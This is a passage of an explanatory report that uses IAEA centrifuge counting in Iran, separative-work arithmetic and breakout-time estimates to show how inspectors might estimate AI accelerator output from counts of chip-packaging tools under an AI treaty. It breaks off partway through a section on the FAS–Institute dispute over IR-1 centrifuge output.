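# Estimating AI Accelerator Output from Packaging-Tool Counts: Lessons from Iranian Centrifuges and Breakout Estimates

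## Enrichment, separative work and accelerator packaging

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Countries enrich uranium to fuel power reactors, but the same machines, called gas centrifuges, can also make material for nuclear weapons. Each centrifuge is a tube that spins at very high speed and raises the share by a small step. For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, counted the centrifuges in Iran's declared plants, and analysts used the counts to estimate how much enriched uranium Iran could produce and how soon. Outsiders face a similar problem with AI accelerators, the processor packages that train and run large AI models. They may be able to count the machines in an assembly plant, but they want to know how many accelerators it produces.

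The gap between a count and an output can be wide even when the count is good. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) lists the machines at Iran's three declared enrichment sites in late May 2025, with an estimate of what one machine of each model does in a year. The estimates are in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment work. The four models that Iran had installed in large numbers were these:

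| Model | Installed | Producing | SWU per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 7,260 | 7,260 | about 0.8 |
| IR-2m | 7,060 | 5,666 | 4 to 5 |
| IR-4 | 4,321 | 2,489 | 4 to 5 |
| IR-6 | 3,256 | 2,552 | 6 to 10 |

For the same halls in the same week, multiplying the producing machines by the lower rates gives about 54,000 SWU a year, while multiplying all the installed machines by the higher rates gives about 95,000. Only the IR-1's rate comes from output that inspectors had reported. For the IR-2m and IR-4, Iran Watch used the capacity of the Pakistani centrifuge they descend from. The top of the IR-6's range is an Iranian claim, one of several performance figures that analysts dispute. The table also leaves out any machines Iran kept elsewhere. Iran had blocked the monitoring of centrifuge production since early 2021, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom stated in June 2024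 that the IAEA did not know how many centrifuges Iran had.

### Enrichment, cascades and tails

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves identically in chemical reactions but has three more neutrons. That makes it 1.27 percent heavier, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, and every enrichment process uses this difference in mass. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

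An enrichment plant needs uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at a fairly low temperature. Inside a centrifuge, the heavier molecules gather towards the outer wall and the lighter ones nearer the centre, so the machine can release one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 than the original gas and another slightly poorer. Because a single pass enriches the gas very little, operators connect centrifuges into a cascade, a group in which each stage enriches the output of the one before. Iran Watch estimates that Iranian cascades held about 166 to 174 centrifuges on average in 2025.

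Centrifuge models also differ widely in how much separative work they do. The World Nuclear Association puts European machines at 40 to 100 SWU a year, and the 13-metre centrifuges that an American company built for a plant in Ohio at about 350. One of those American machines would do the work of more than 400 IR-1s. Estimating the capacity of a plant with 3,000 centrifuges therefore requires knowing which model it uses.

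The depleted uranium left after enrichment, called tails, still contains some uranium-235, and the operator can adjust how much. Western plants typically leave about 0.22 percent and Russian plants 0.10 percent, according to the World Nuclear Association. Extracting more uranium-235 from the feed saves uranium but requires more separative work. A kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent takes 10.4 kg of natural uranium and 7.9 SWU if the tails are at 0.25 percent, and 9.4 kg and 8.9 SWU if they are at 0.20 percent. The product is identical in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to determine how much separative work was done.

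### Separative work

Two equations keep track of the material. Let F, P and T be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails, and let f, p and t be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium appears or disappears in the plant, and neither does any uranium-235, so, as MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) sets out in slightly different symbols:

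F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

Solving them for the feed gives F = P·(p − t)/(f − t). The three shares and the amount of product therefore determine the amounts of feed and tails.

The equations track material and are silent on effort. For that, engineers use the separative-work formula:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

The value function, V, assigns a number to uranium at any enrichment. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, so its V is already fairly high. Separative work is the total value of the material leaving the plant minus the value of the material that entered, where value is mass times V. Because V is a pure number, separative work is measured in kilograms, although it is not the weight of any material.

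In an ideal cascade, separative work is proportional to the total flow of material through the cascade, and hence to the equipment and energy required. MIT states this property without proof. It makes the formula useful to someone counting machines, because twice the separative work takes twice as many machines, or the same machines running for twice as long. Capacities also add up, so one can sum IR-1s and IR-6s into a single figure for a plant if the rate for each model is right.

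Take 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent, made from natural uranium at 0.7 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent. The feed comes to (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.007 − 0.003), or 224.25 kg, which leaves 223.25 kg of tails. The three values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.007) = 4.885. Then:

SWU = 1 × 1.758 + 223.25 × 5.771 − 224.25 × 4.885 ≈ 195

Twenty-five kilograms would take about 4,870 SWU and 5.6 tonnes of natural uranium. (With natural uranium at the more exact 0.711 percent, the work per kilogram drops to 193 SWU, a difference too small to matter here.)

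The product contributes less than 2 to that sum. Nearly all of the 195 is the difference between two much larger numbers, about 1,290 for the tails and 1,100 for the feed, and a modest change in the tails shifts it noticeably. These are the results for the same kilogram at three tails levels:

| Tails | Natural uranium needed | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 180 kg | 229 SWU |
| 0.3 percent | 224 kg | 195 SWU |
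| 0.4 percent | 299 kg | 172 SWU |

An analyst who sees the product and assumes tails of 0.3 percent overestimates the centrifuges' work by 13 percent if the plant ran at 0.4 percent. An analyst can also underestimate a plant's speed, because a plant with plenty of uranium can finish sooner by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

Most of the work of enrichment comes early. To get from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to reactor grade, a plant has to process a large mass of material that is almost entirely uranium-238, and much less material remains to be processed after that. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) estimates that uranium enriched to 60 percent has already received over 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. An estimate that counts only machines therefore misses the work already done on stocks of partly enriched uranium.

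SWU are normally calculated from kilograms of uranium, but some people use kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which weighs about 1.48 times as much as the uranium in it. This raises the SWU figure for the same work by the same factor. Iran Watch suspects that some Iranian claims about centrifuge performance use the larger figure.

### Breakout time and Iran's programme

Breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon. The simplest estimate divides the separative work required by the separative work the plant can do in a year. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, assumed that 5,000 SWU were required and that Iran had 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges, each producing 1 SWU a year. He estimated a breakout time of six to seven months from natural uranium, or three months if Iran drew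 on its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent.

Governments cared about breakout time because it limited how much warning they would have. Heinonen describes it as having to cover both detecting a violation and acting on it. Breakout time leaves out everything that follows enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that it ends when a country has enough uranium hexafluoride for one bomb, and that turning the gas into a usable weapon would take several months or longer. The association also doubts the assumption of a single weapon, since a country would be unlikely to break out of its treaty obligations for one untested device. Lincy and Milhollin accordingly estimate the time for five weapons as well as for one.

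Analysts disagree on how much uranium is "enough". Heinonen uses the IAEA's quantity, about 27 kg. David Albright and Burkhard use 25 kg in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, which they wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), Albright's research group and the source of many of the best-known breakout estimates. Lincy and Milhollin use 20 kg, including an allowance of about a fifth for material lost in later processing.

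The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. The IAEA's is a fixed quantity that its inspectors can apply to any country, while Lincy and Milhollin were trying to judge what Iran in particular would need. They acknowledge that some experts think Iran could manage with less. With tails at 0.3 percent, assuming 27 kg instead of 20 raises the work required by 35 percent, from about 3,890 SWU to about 5,260, regardless of how many centrifuges Iran has. Published breakout times are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same quantity.

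The programme became public in August 2002, when Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, according to the Associated Press' *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026). A second plant at Fordow, which Iran had built in secret for about 3,000 centrifuges, became public in 2009. In 2015 Iran and the world powers agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran to 6,104 installed IR-1s, 5,060 of them enriching, and to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the plants at Natanz and Fordow. A wider war began on February 28, 2026, according to Davenport's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (2026). Nine months later it had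 reached a stalemate, and President Trump said that he no longer sought an agreement, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in mid-November that Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the facilities bombed in 2025, so they have not been able to repeat their counts.

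### How an AI accelerator goes together

An AI accelerator is a package of several dies, which are small pieces of silicon that carry circuits. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to them. Each HBM stack consists of memory dies bonded on top of one another, so that a lot of data can pass through a small area at once. In the common design, the logic dies and HBM stacks rest on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The interposer sits on the substrate, a base with coarser wiring that connects the package to a circuit board. Some designs replace the full interposer with small silicon bridges.

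A packaging tool is a machine that stacks, bonds or assembles dies into a finished package. *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (Patel, 2022), a survey for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two ways to join the parts. In the standard method, flip chip, a placement tool sets dies on a substrate or interposer, and an oven then heats dozens or even thousands of packages together until the solder melts. This is fast and cheap, but the materials in a package expand at different rates when heated, so parts can warp and some solder balls can make poor contact.

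A thermocompression bonder positions one die at a time, presses it down and heats it from above, which keeps the rest of the package cooler and makes the joints more even. The method suits the very thin dies that HBM needs. In a 12-die stack that the memory maker SK Hynix was preparing, each die was 30 microns thick. When Patel was writing in January 2022, every form of HBM relied on thermocompression bonding, though the industry was already considering hybrid bonding as a successor.

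Thermocompression bonding makes a better joint but is slower. Patel estimated that an advanced thermocompression bonder placed roughly 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and cost about $1.25 million, while an advanced flip-chip placement tool placed 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour and cost about $450,000. He added that the numbers vary widely with the accuracy required. They are also nearly five years old, and they measure dies placed rather than working accelerators. A 12-die stack needs all its dies joined properly, and a package can pass through every machine and fail later. Patel cites AMD's Fiji graphics processors, an early product built on an interposer, which had high failure rates because the process did not produce perfect bonds.

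Owning a bonder also doesn't mean using it for accelerators. Intel had nearly 300 thermocompression tools at the time, far more than its advanced packaging required, and it used many of them on ordinary processors for which flip chip would have been good enough. An Intel engineer told Patel that on such expensive products the cost of the tool was trivial compared with the cost of lost yield. Multiplying the number of tools by an hourly rate would therefore have greatly overestimated Intel's output of advanced packages. Iran's idle centrifuges create a milder version of this problem, since a centrifuge running in an enrichment plant is at least enriching uranium.

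An agreement limiting AI chips would need a way to check how many a country was making, but finished accelerators are hard to count because they are small, numerous and easy to move. Packaging tools are fewer and stay in the factory, and every accelerator has to pass through some of them. A count of tools might therefore help inspectors estimate the most a country could produce, or spot a declaration that was far too low. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the broader case for borrowing from nuclear inspection, although the approach it examines relies on mechanisms built into the chips.

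## Counting the centrifuges

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They still could not tell how many centrifuges Iran had. A centrifuge starts as parts in a workshop. After technicians assemble and test it, it may go into storage, into a cascade at a plant Iran has declared to the IAEA, or to a secret site. In a cascade, it may be enriching uranium or standing idle. Inspectors could count the cascades at declared plants and see which ones were receiving gas, but any figure for the rest was an estimate.

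### Installed and enriching

Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, worked out two totals from the IAEA's figures for February 2025. Iran had about 20,600 installed centrifuges, with a capacity of roughly 58,800 SWU a year. Only 16,880 of them were enriching uranium, with a capacity of about 43,800. At Fordow and the main plant at Natanz, the difference came down to whole cascades:

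| Plant and model | Cascades installed | Cascades enriching |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, IR-1 | 36 | 36 |
| Natanz, IR-2m | 39 | 27 |
| Natanz, IR-4 | 18 | 12 |
| Natanz, IR-6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fordow, IR-1 | 6 | 6 |
| Fordow, IR-6 | 10 | 7 |

All the IR-1 cascades were running. The idle machines were advanced models, which do more work each, so they made up 18 percent of the installed machines but about a quarter of the installed capacity. (The true share is probably a little lower. The rows in the Institute's table of enriching machines add up to about 45,600 SWU, and the published total seems to omit an underground pilot area at Natanz, although the machine count includes the 411 centrifuges there. Adding them brings the idle share down to 22 percent.)

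Installed cascades can stay idle for a long time. At Fordow, Iran had not yet begun to install the stations that would feed gas into three of its IR-6 cascades and collect the product. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) describes an earlier and much longer delay at Natanz, where Iran finished installing six IR-2m cascades by August 2013 but did not enrich uranium with them. The IAEA first reported an IR-2m cascade in production there in November 2020. Counting the 2013 machines as working capacity would have meant including output from about a thousand idle centrifuges.

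Even a centrifuge with gas in it may not be adding to the stock of enriched uranium. In February 2025 Iran was testing 21 single machines with natural uranium at its pilot plant, without accumulating any product. Under the JCPOA it had tested whole cascades of advanced centrifuges in the same way.

An analyst estimating Iran's current uranium production should count only the machines that are enriching, but a breakout estimate should also include the idle ones, because Iran could start them. Albright and colleagues based their fastest scenario on all ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow, including three that apparently still lacked their gas stations. This is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, but it relies on an assumption about how quickly Iran could install the missing stations.

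The machine counts are partly calculated. The IAEA often reports the number of cascades and the maximum number of machines each may contain, and analysts multiply the two. For the same ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow, Albright and colleagues estimate 1,660 centrifuges and Iran Watch estimates 1,742. Iran Watch used a reported total of 350 machines for the two older cascades and assumed 174 for each of the eight newer ones, while Albright and colleagues' figure averages 166 per cascade.

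A gap of 5 percent hardly matters here, but the multiplication can produce larger errors. In one passage the Institute equates two new IR-2m cascades with 1,044 machines, which is the number in six cascades, although its overall total is correct. Iran had also told the IAEA that it planned a single cascade of 1,152 IR-6s. Counting that cascade as the usual 174 machines would have made the total almost 1,000 too low.

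Iran Watch counted 3,930 advanced centrifuges that Iran had installed but was not using at the end of May 2025, shortly before the Israeli and American strikes. Its figures imply that since February Iran had started four more IR-2m cascades at the main Natanz plant and installed five more IR-4 cascades. Iran was installing new centrifuges about as fast as it was starting up earlier ones.

### Estimating machines from floor area

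Analysts have no reported cascades to multiply at a secret plant, but if they know of a suspicious building, they can estimate how many centrifuges would fit inside. Iran Watch assumes about one square metre per machine, the space Iran used at Natanz. At that density, a hall with 3,000 square metres of usable floor could hold about 3,000 centrifuges.

The same figure shows how small a secret plant could be. Three thousand centrifuges need about twice the area of a professional ice hockey rink, and 1,000 need about two and a half basketball courts.

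Fordow, which is inside a mountain near the city of Qom, is the reference case because Iran built it in secret and outsiders later learned what it contained. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Days later the leaders of the United States, France and the United Kingdom announced that their intelligence services already knew of it. When inspectors first entered Fordow that October, they found mounting pads and pipes but no centrifuges. In May 2025 the plant held 2,786 centrifuges by Iran Watch's count. The design figure of about 3,000 was therefore a good guide to the eventual number, but not to the number installed in 2009.

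Floor area shows how many machines a building could hold at most, but a country may never fill the space. Natanz has two large underground halls. According to Albright and colleagues, each has room for eight units of 18 cascades, or about 25,000 centrifuges. In February 2025, one of the halls contained no centrifuges, more than twenty years after satellites photographed both under construction. An estimate from floor area would have put the main plant at about 50,000 machines, when about 16,600 were installed and 13,500 were enriching.

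The allowance of one square metre also depends more on the layout than on the machines. Voûte and Lincy give the casing of an IR-1 as 20 centimetres wide and that of an IR-6 as 30. Even an IR-6 takes up less than a tenth of a square metre, and the rest is for pipes, equipment and access. A designer short of space might fit in more machines than the Natanz figure suggests. The size of a hall doesn't show which model is inside, and in 2009 analysts who accepted the figure of 3,000 centrifuges at Fordow still disagreed about what the plant could produce.

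Analysts have had to rely more heavily on floor area in North Korea, where IAEA inspectors have not worked since 2009. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker an enrichment plant at Yongbyon and told him it contained 2,000 centrifuges. By 2013 satellite images showed that the building had roughly doubled in size, and analysts inferred that it had room for about 4,000. In 2021 North Korea added about 1,000 square metres, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute estimated that the extra space could hold another 1,000 centrifuges.

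Those estimates remain largely unconfirmed. Photographs that North Korea released in September 2024 showed long rows of centrifuges, which makes it more likely that the country fills the halls it builds. But the photographs did not provide a total for Yongbyon to compare with the estimates.

### Counting parts as Iran made them

Inspectors who monitor the workshops can put an upper limit on the number of centrifuges without finding the halls. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, which spins inside the casing. In Iran's main models, the rotor has more than one tube, joined by flexible connectors called bellows that help it survive high speeds. An IR-2m has two carbon-fibre tubes and one steel bellows, according to Voûte and Lincy. An inspector who knows how many tubes and bellows Iran has made can therefore work out the largest number of IR-2ms it could have assembled.

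The JCPOA required Iran to give the IAEA an initial inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside finished centrifuges, and to report every change. Inspectors could count and number the parts and use cameras and seals to keep track of them. Iran also had to declare the equipment it used to make these parts, such as machines for winding carbon fibre, and let the IAEA monitor it continuously.

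The check is simple arithmetic. If Iran had 1,000 rotor tubes at the start of a year, made 200 and broke 50, inspectors should find 1,150 at the end. If they found only 1,000, Iran would have to explain the missing 150. The method depends on inspectors seeing all production, because tubes made in a workshop Iran had concealed would not appear in the inventory.

Iran ended this monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped letting inspectors into the workshops where it made centrifuge parts and assembled and tested the machines. Some of the IAEA's equipment stayed in place, and in September Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement on servicing it. Iran then excluded a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, arguing that its security and judicial authorities were still investigating the site. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called this contrary to the agreement, as the International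 Crisis Group recounts. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the JCPOA.

The IAEA (2025) reported that it had therefore lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record, of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still possessed, and that it would not be able to restore it. Even if inspectors returned and counted every rotor Iran showed them, they could not tell whether any were missing, because they would have no independent production figure to compare with their count. Inspectors kept counting the machines installed at Natanz and Fordow until the 2025 strikes, so analysts knew fairly precisely how many centrifuges were installed but very little about those in storage.

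Iran Watch used the installed machines to estimate how many others Iran might have. It took the number of each advanced model at declared sites when monitoring stopped, including machines that Iran was still installing, and subtracted that from the number in May 2025. It then supposed that Iran had made 10 percent more than the difference:

| Model | February 2021 | May 2025 | Increase | 10 percent of increase |
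|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | 690 | 7,060 | 6,370 | 637 |
| IR-4 | 300 | 4,321 | 4,021 | 402 |
| IR-6 | 302 | 3,256 | 2,954 | 295 |
| Total | 1,292 | 14,637 | 13,345 | 1,334 |

Iran Watch assumes the 10 percent surplus without citing evidence, and presents the 1,334 machines as what Iran would have if the assumption were true. The precision of that total comes entirely from the installed counts. A surplus of 5 percent would give about 670 machines, and 25 percent would give over 3,300.

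The increase of 13,345 is firmer, although it is not quite a production figure either. Iran Watch treats it as the minimum Iran is likely to have made. Production would have been higher if Iran had to replace machines that broke. It could also have been lower, because some of the IR-2ms installed later may have come out of storage. Iran already had six cascades of them in 2013, more than the 690 machines in the February 2021 column.

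Given the scale of its programme, Iran could plausibly have had a surplus of about 1,300 advanced centrifuges in storage at some point. It added an average of about 260 a month over the period, so the surplus would equal about five months of production at that pace. In the 105-day reporting period ending in February 2025, Iran installed two IR-2m cascades and six IR-4 cascades at Natanz, or about 1,340 machines. But the installation figures don't show whether surplus machines were waiting for a place at Natanz or had been set aside for a secret plant. Albright and colleagues write that Iran was stockpiling advanced centrifuges without the IAEA's knowledge, but they don't say how many.

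The uncertainty matters because a secret plant would not need many machines. The smallest plant Iran Watch considered has 1,044 centrifuges in six cascades, fewer than the assumed surplus. Albright and colleagues point out that relatively few cascades would be enough to bring Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to weapon grade.

Neither figure includes the older IR-1s. According to Voûte and Lincy, Iran had about 6,000 of them in operation in August 2021 and thousands more in storage. Iran Watch leaves them out of its scenarios for secret plants because their low output would require a larger site.

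### Which centrifuges survived the strikes

Analysts reached different conclusions about the June 2025 strikes. The Institute concluded that September that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iran Watch had listed almost the same number as installed at Natanz and Fordow (21,951, including test machines), so the Institute was evidently counting idle machines as lost along with running ones.

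Iran Watch thought some of the idle machines might be salvageable. Vibration or a sudden loss of power can destroy a running centrifuge even if no bomb hits it, but an idle one is less vulnerable to both. If Iran recovered three-quarters of the 3,930 idle machines, it could equip a plant about the size of Fordow. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* also treats these machines as possibly salvageable, but notes that the strikes damaged many of the sites where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that some centrifuges had likely survived.

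The argument about idle machines is sound but incomplete. About 3,200 of the 3,930 idle machines belonged to the main underground plant at Natanz, where most of the running machines were too. Being switched off would not have protected them from a direct hit or a falling roof. Any that survived might still be out of reach, and no inspector has been inside the plant to check.

The war that began in February 2026 made checking harder. Satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the same plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By June 2026, inspectors had been able to visit only one declared facility since the fighting began, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which does not enrich uranium. The IAEA told its member states that it "cannot provide any information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges" and did not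 know whether Iran was still making them.

Reports from the autumn were clearer about the plants than about the machines. The above-ground plant at Natanz was destroyed, and the underground plants at Natanz and Fordow were widely believed to be out of action, according to an October 7 Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Not even Israel claimed that Iran was enriching uranium. On October 27 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026). This is useful evidence about the bombed sites, but it does not rule out production at a workshop the IAEA has never seen.

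The number and location of Iran's centrifuges were still unknown. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) had listed centrifuges built before the war but never installed among the things inspectors needed to verify. A year later, inspectors had not been able to start. The uncertainty also affected diplomacy. In October Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, and The Straits Times noted that any reduction would probably have to be measured against what Iran had before the bombing.

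There is also a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that appears to have survived the strikes largely intact. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. In February, Iran had told the agency only that the plant had been attacked. How many centrifuges it holds, if any, remains unknown.

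## Measuring what one centrifuge produces

An analyst converts a count of centrifuges into a capacity by multiplying it by the separative work that one machine does in a year. Nobody outside Iran had a reliable figure for its machines. Iranian officials had mentioned it only a few times. IAEA inspectors did not collect it because the agency accepts that it is commercially sensitive, as Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained in NEI Magazine. Analysts had to estimate it, and their published estimates for the IR-1 fell from as much as 15 SWU a year in 2003 to as little as 0.44 in 2009, although Iran was using the same model throughout.

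### Estimates for the IR-1 from 2003 to 2010

Joshua Pollack, an arms control analyst, collected every published estimate he could find and listed them in Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010). There were 33. He labelled an estimate "actual" if it described the average of real machines, and "nominal" if it described the most that the design could do on paper. These are some of the "actual" estimates:

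| Date | Basis | SWU per machine per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Official sources | 7 to 15 |
| May 2003 | Iranian data | 6 to 7 |
| September 2003 | Senior Western officials | 2 |
| May 2006 | Statement by Iran's nuclear chief | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| January 2008 | The same statement | 1.36 |
| February 2009 | Cascades running at 27 to 36 percent of capacity | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| November 2009 | IAEA reports | 1.0 to 1.5 |
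| December 2009 | IAEA reports | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| February 2010 | Several sources | 0.5 to 1.0 |

The earliest figures came from Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade journalist writing just as IAEA inspectors first saw the IR-1. Pollack suspects that the inspectors were comparing it with more modern centrifuges, although its design dated from the 1960s. Within six months the Institute was reporting 2 SWU.

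The estimates then fell in bursts, each following new information. Between 2003 and 2005, while Iran was starting up its pilot plant, analysts worked out which European machines the IR-1 descended from. In 2006 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, gave detailed figures on television, and "actual" estimates began to drop below 2. The last burst came in late 2009, when several analysts used the IAEA's accumulated reports on the main Natanz plant to calculate figures below 1.

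Pollack also noticed that newcomers were usually the first to lower the estimate, and established analysts followed. The newcomers were David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute in 2003 and 2004, Jeffrey Lewis and a correspondent who signed himself "Feynman" in 2006, and Oelrich and Barzashka of FAS in 2009. Pollack later realised that Andreas Persbo had published a figure below 1 several months before Oelrich and Barzashka. He thought people might have missed it because Persbo gave it as a percentage of a nominal figure.

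Three or four episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that new data did not change the accepted figure until somebody did the calculation. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) later put the average at less than 0.5 for the months up to May 2008, but nobody on Pollack's list published an "actual" figure below 1 until February 2009. By 2009 the Institute, which had lowered the estimate in 2003, was defending a higher figure than the newcomers'.

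### Officials, designs and measured output

An analyst could get a figure for the IR-1's output by asking officials, calculating it from the design, or working back from what a plant had produced.

Readers usually could not check officials' figures because the officials were anonymous. In FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich wrote that the commonly cited performance of the IR-1 rested on hearsay at best and circular citations at worst. He was just as wary of named Iranian officials, since they treated the programme as a matter of national pride and had a reason to exaggerate.

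A calculation from the design can be checked if people agree on the design. In 2004 the Institute reported that the IR-1 was a copy of the 4M, a centrifuge from the European company Urenco that was said to produce about 3 SWU a year. Hibbs reported instead that it came from two other Urenco machines. One of these, the CNOR, also produced about 3 SWU, but its rotor had six segments, each contributing about 0.5, and the IR-1's had four, so the IR-1 should produce about 2. Houston Wood used computer models of gas flow, validated by the American centrifuge programme, to estimate a maximum of 2.1 to 2.2 for the IR-1's Pakistani predecessor. Most analysts ended up near Hibbs's figure, according to Arms Control Wonk, while Albright and his colleagues stayed at 3.

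Either number is an upper limit that assumes the centrifuge works perfectly. When operators connect 164 machines in a cascade, they lose some separative work because gas of different enrichments mixes between stages and some material stays in the equipment. Barzashka and Oelrich add that the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold Iran the technology, had supplied it with defective IR-1 parts.

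Plant output reflects all these losses. IAEA inspectors record how much uranium hexafluoride enters and leaves the cascades, how enriched it is, and how many machines are operating. An analyst can use these records to calculate the average separative work per machine, but can't tell from the average alone whether a low average is due to poor machines or poorly connected cascades.

Oelrich argued against treating such a figure as one more expert opinion. In FAS's *Flight Testing a Centrifuge*, he compared the IR-1 to a North Korean missile. Before a test flight, analysts can ask people who might know the missile's range, or estimate it from photographs and similar rockets. Once the missile flies, radar measures its performance. If the earlier estimates were far off, analysts can usefully investigate why, but averaging them with the radar data would only make the measurement worse.

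The average he had in mind came from Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), in which Pollack took six "actual" estimates and calculated a mean of 0.97 SWU, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.83. Pollack reasoned that individual errors would largely cancel out. As he acknowledged, this works only if the errors are independent. These were not, because the two highest single figures, 1.46 and 1.362, both came from Aghazadeh's statement. Pollack later decided it was better not to combine the numbers, because none of the experts had said how confident they were.

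Oelrich was right about the averaging. Calling the result a measurement was less accurate, because nobody had measured the separative work of an IR-1 at Natanz. Analysts calculated the rate from uranium weights and machine counts, and it depended on which weights and which count they used. Oelrich also accepted that people can measure a machine's performance and still disagree about its potential. For example, a missile whose third stage explodes has a measured range, but it might fly further once its makers fix the fault.

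### Working back from output to one machine

The calculation applies the separative-work formula in reverse. In the second half of 2009, Natanz was producing about 2.75 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride a day, or about 1,004 kg a year. Dividing by 1.48 gives the mass of uranium in that compound, about 679 kg.

Suppose that the product was 3.49 percent uranium-235, the natural uranium 0.711 percent and the tails 0.46 percent. Each kilogram of product then took 12.07 kg of feed and left 11.07 kg of tails. The values are V(0.0349) = 3.088, V(0.0046) = 5.328 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so for one kilogram:

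SWU = 3.088 + 11.07 × 5.328 − 12.07 × 4.869 ≈ 3.30

For 679 kg this comes to about 2,240 SWU a year. The IAEA reported 4,920 machines operating at the end of May, 4,592 in August and 3,936 in early November, an average of about 4,500. Each machine therefore produced about 0.50 SWU a year.

The result changes with the tails and the number of machines:

| Tails | Plant total (SWU a year) | 4,920 machines | 4,500 machines | 3,936 machines | 2,250 machines |
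|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 percent | 2,240 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 percent | 2,460 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 percent | 3,250 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.44 |

Iran logged about 31 kg of feed a day. With 2.75 kg of product, that implies tails of about 0.44 percent. Tails of 0.25 percent would change the estimate substantially, but the plant would then have needed only about 19 kg of feed a day. The realistic choice was between 0.40 and 0.46 percent, which changes the estimate by about 10 percent.

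The machine count matters more. Using the November count instead of the May count raises the rate per machine by 25 percent. If only half of the 4,500 machines were running, each running machine produced twice the average. Feed and product figures can't settle how many were running, because 2,250 machines could have produced the same uranium as 4,500 machines that were half as productive.

### The dispute between FAS and the Institute

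In November 2009 Oelrich and Barzashka argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the 3,000 IR-1s planned for Fordow were too few to be of much use in a weapons programme. Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* gives the rate they used, 0.44 SWU a year per centrifuge. They had calculated it from IAEA data on Natanz and assumed that Fordow would perform about as well in the near term.

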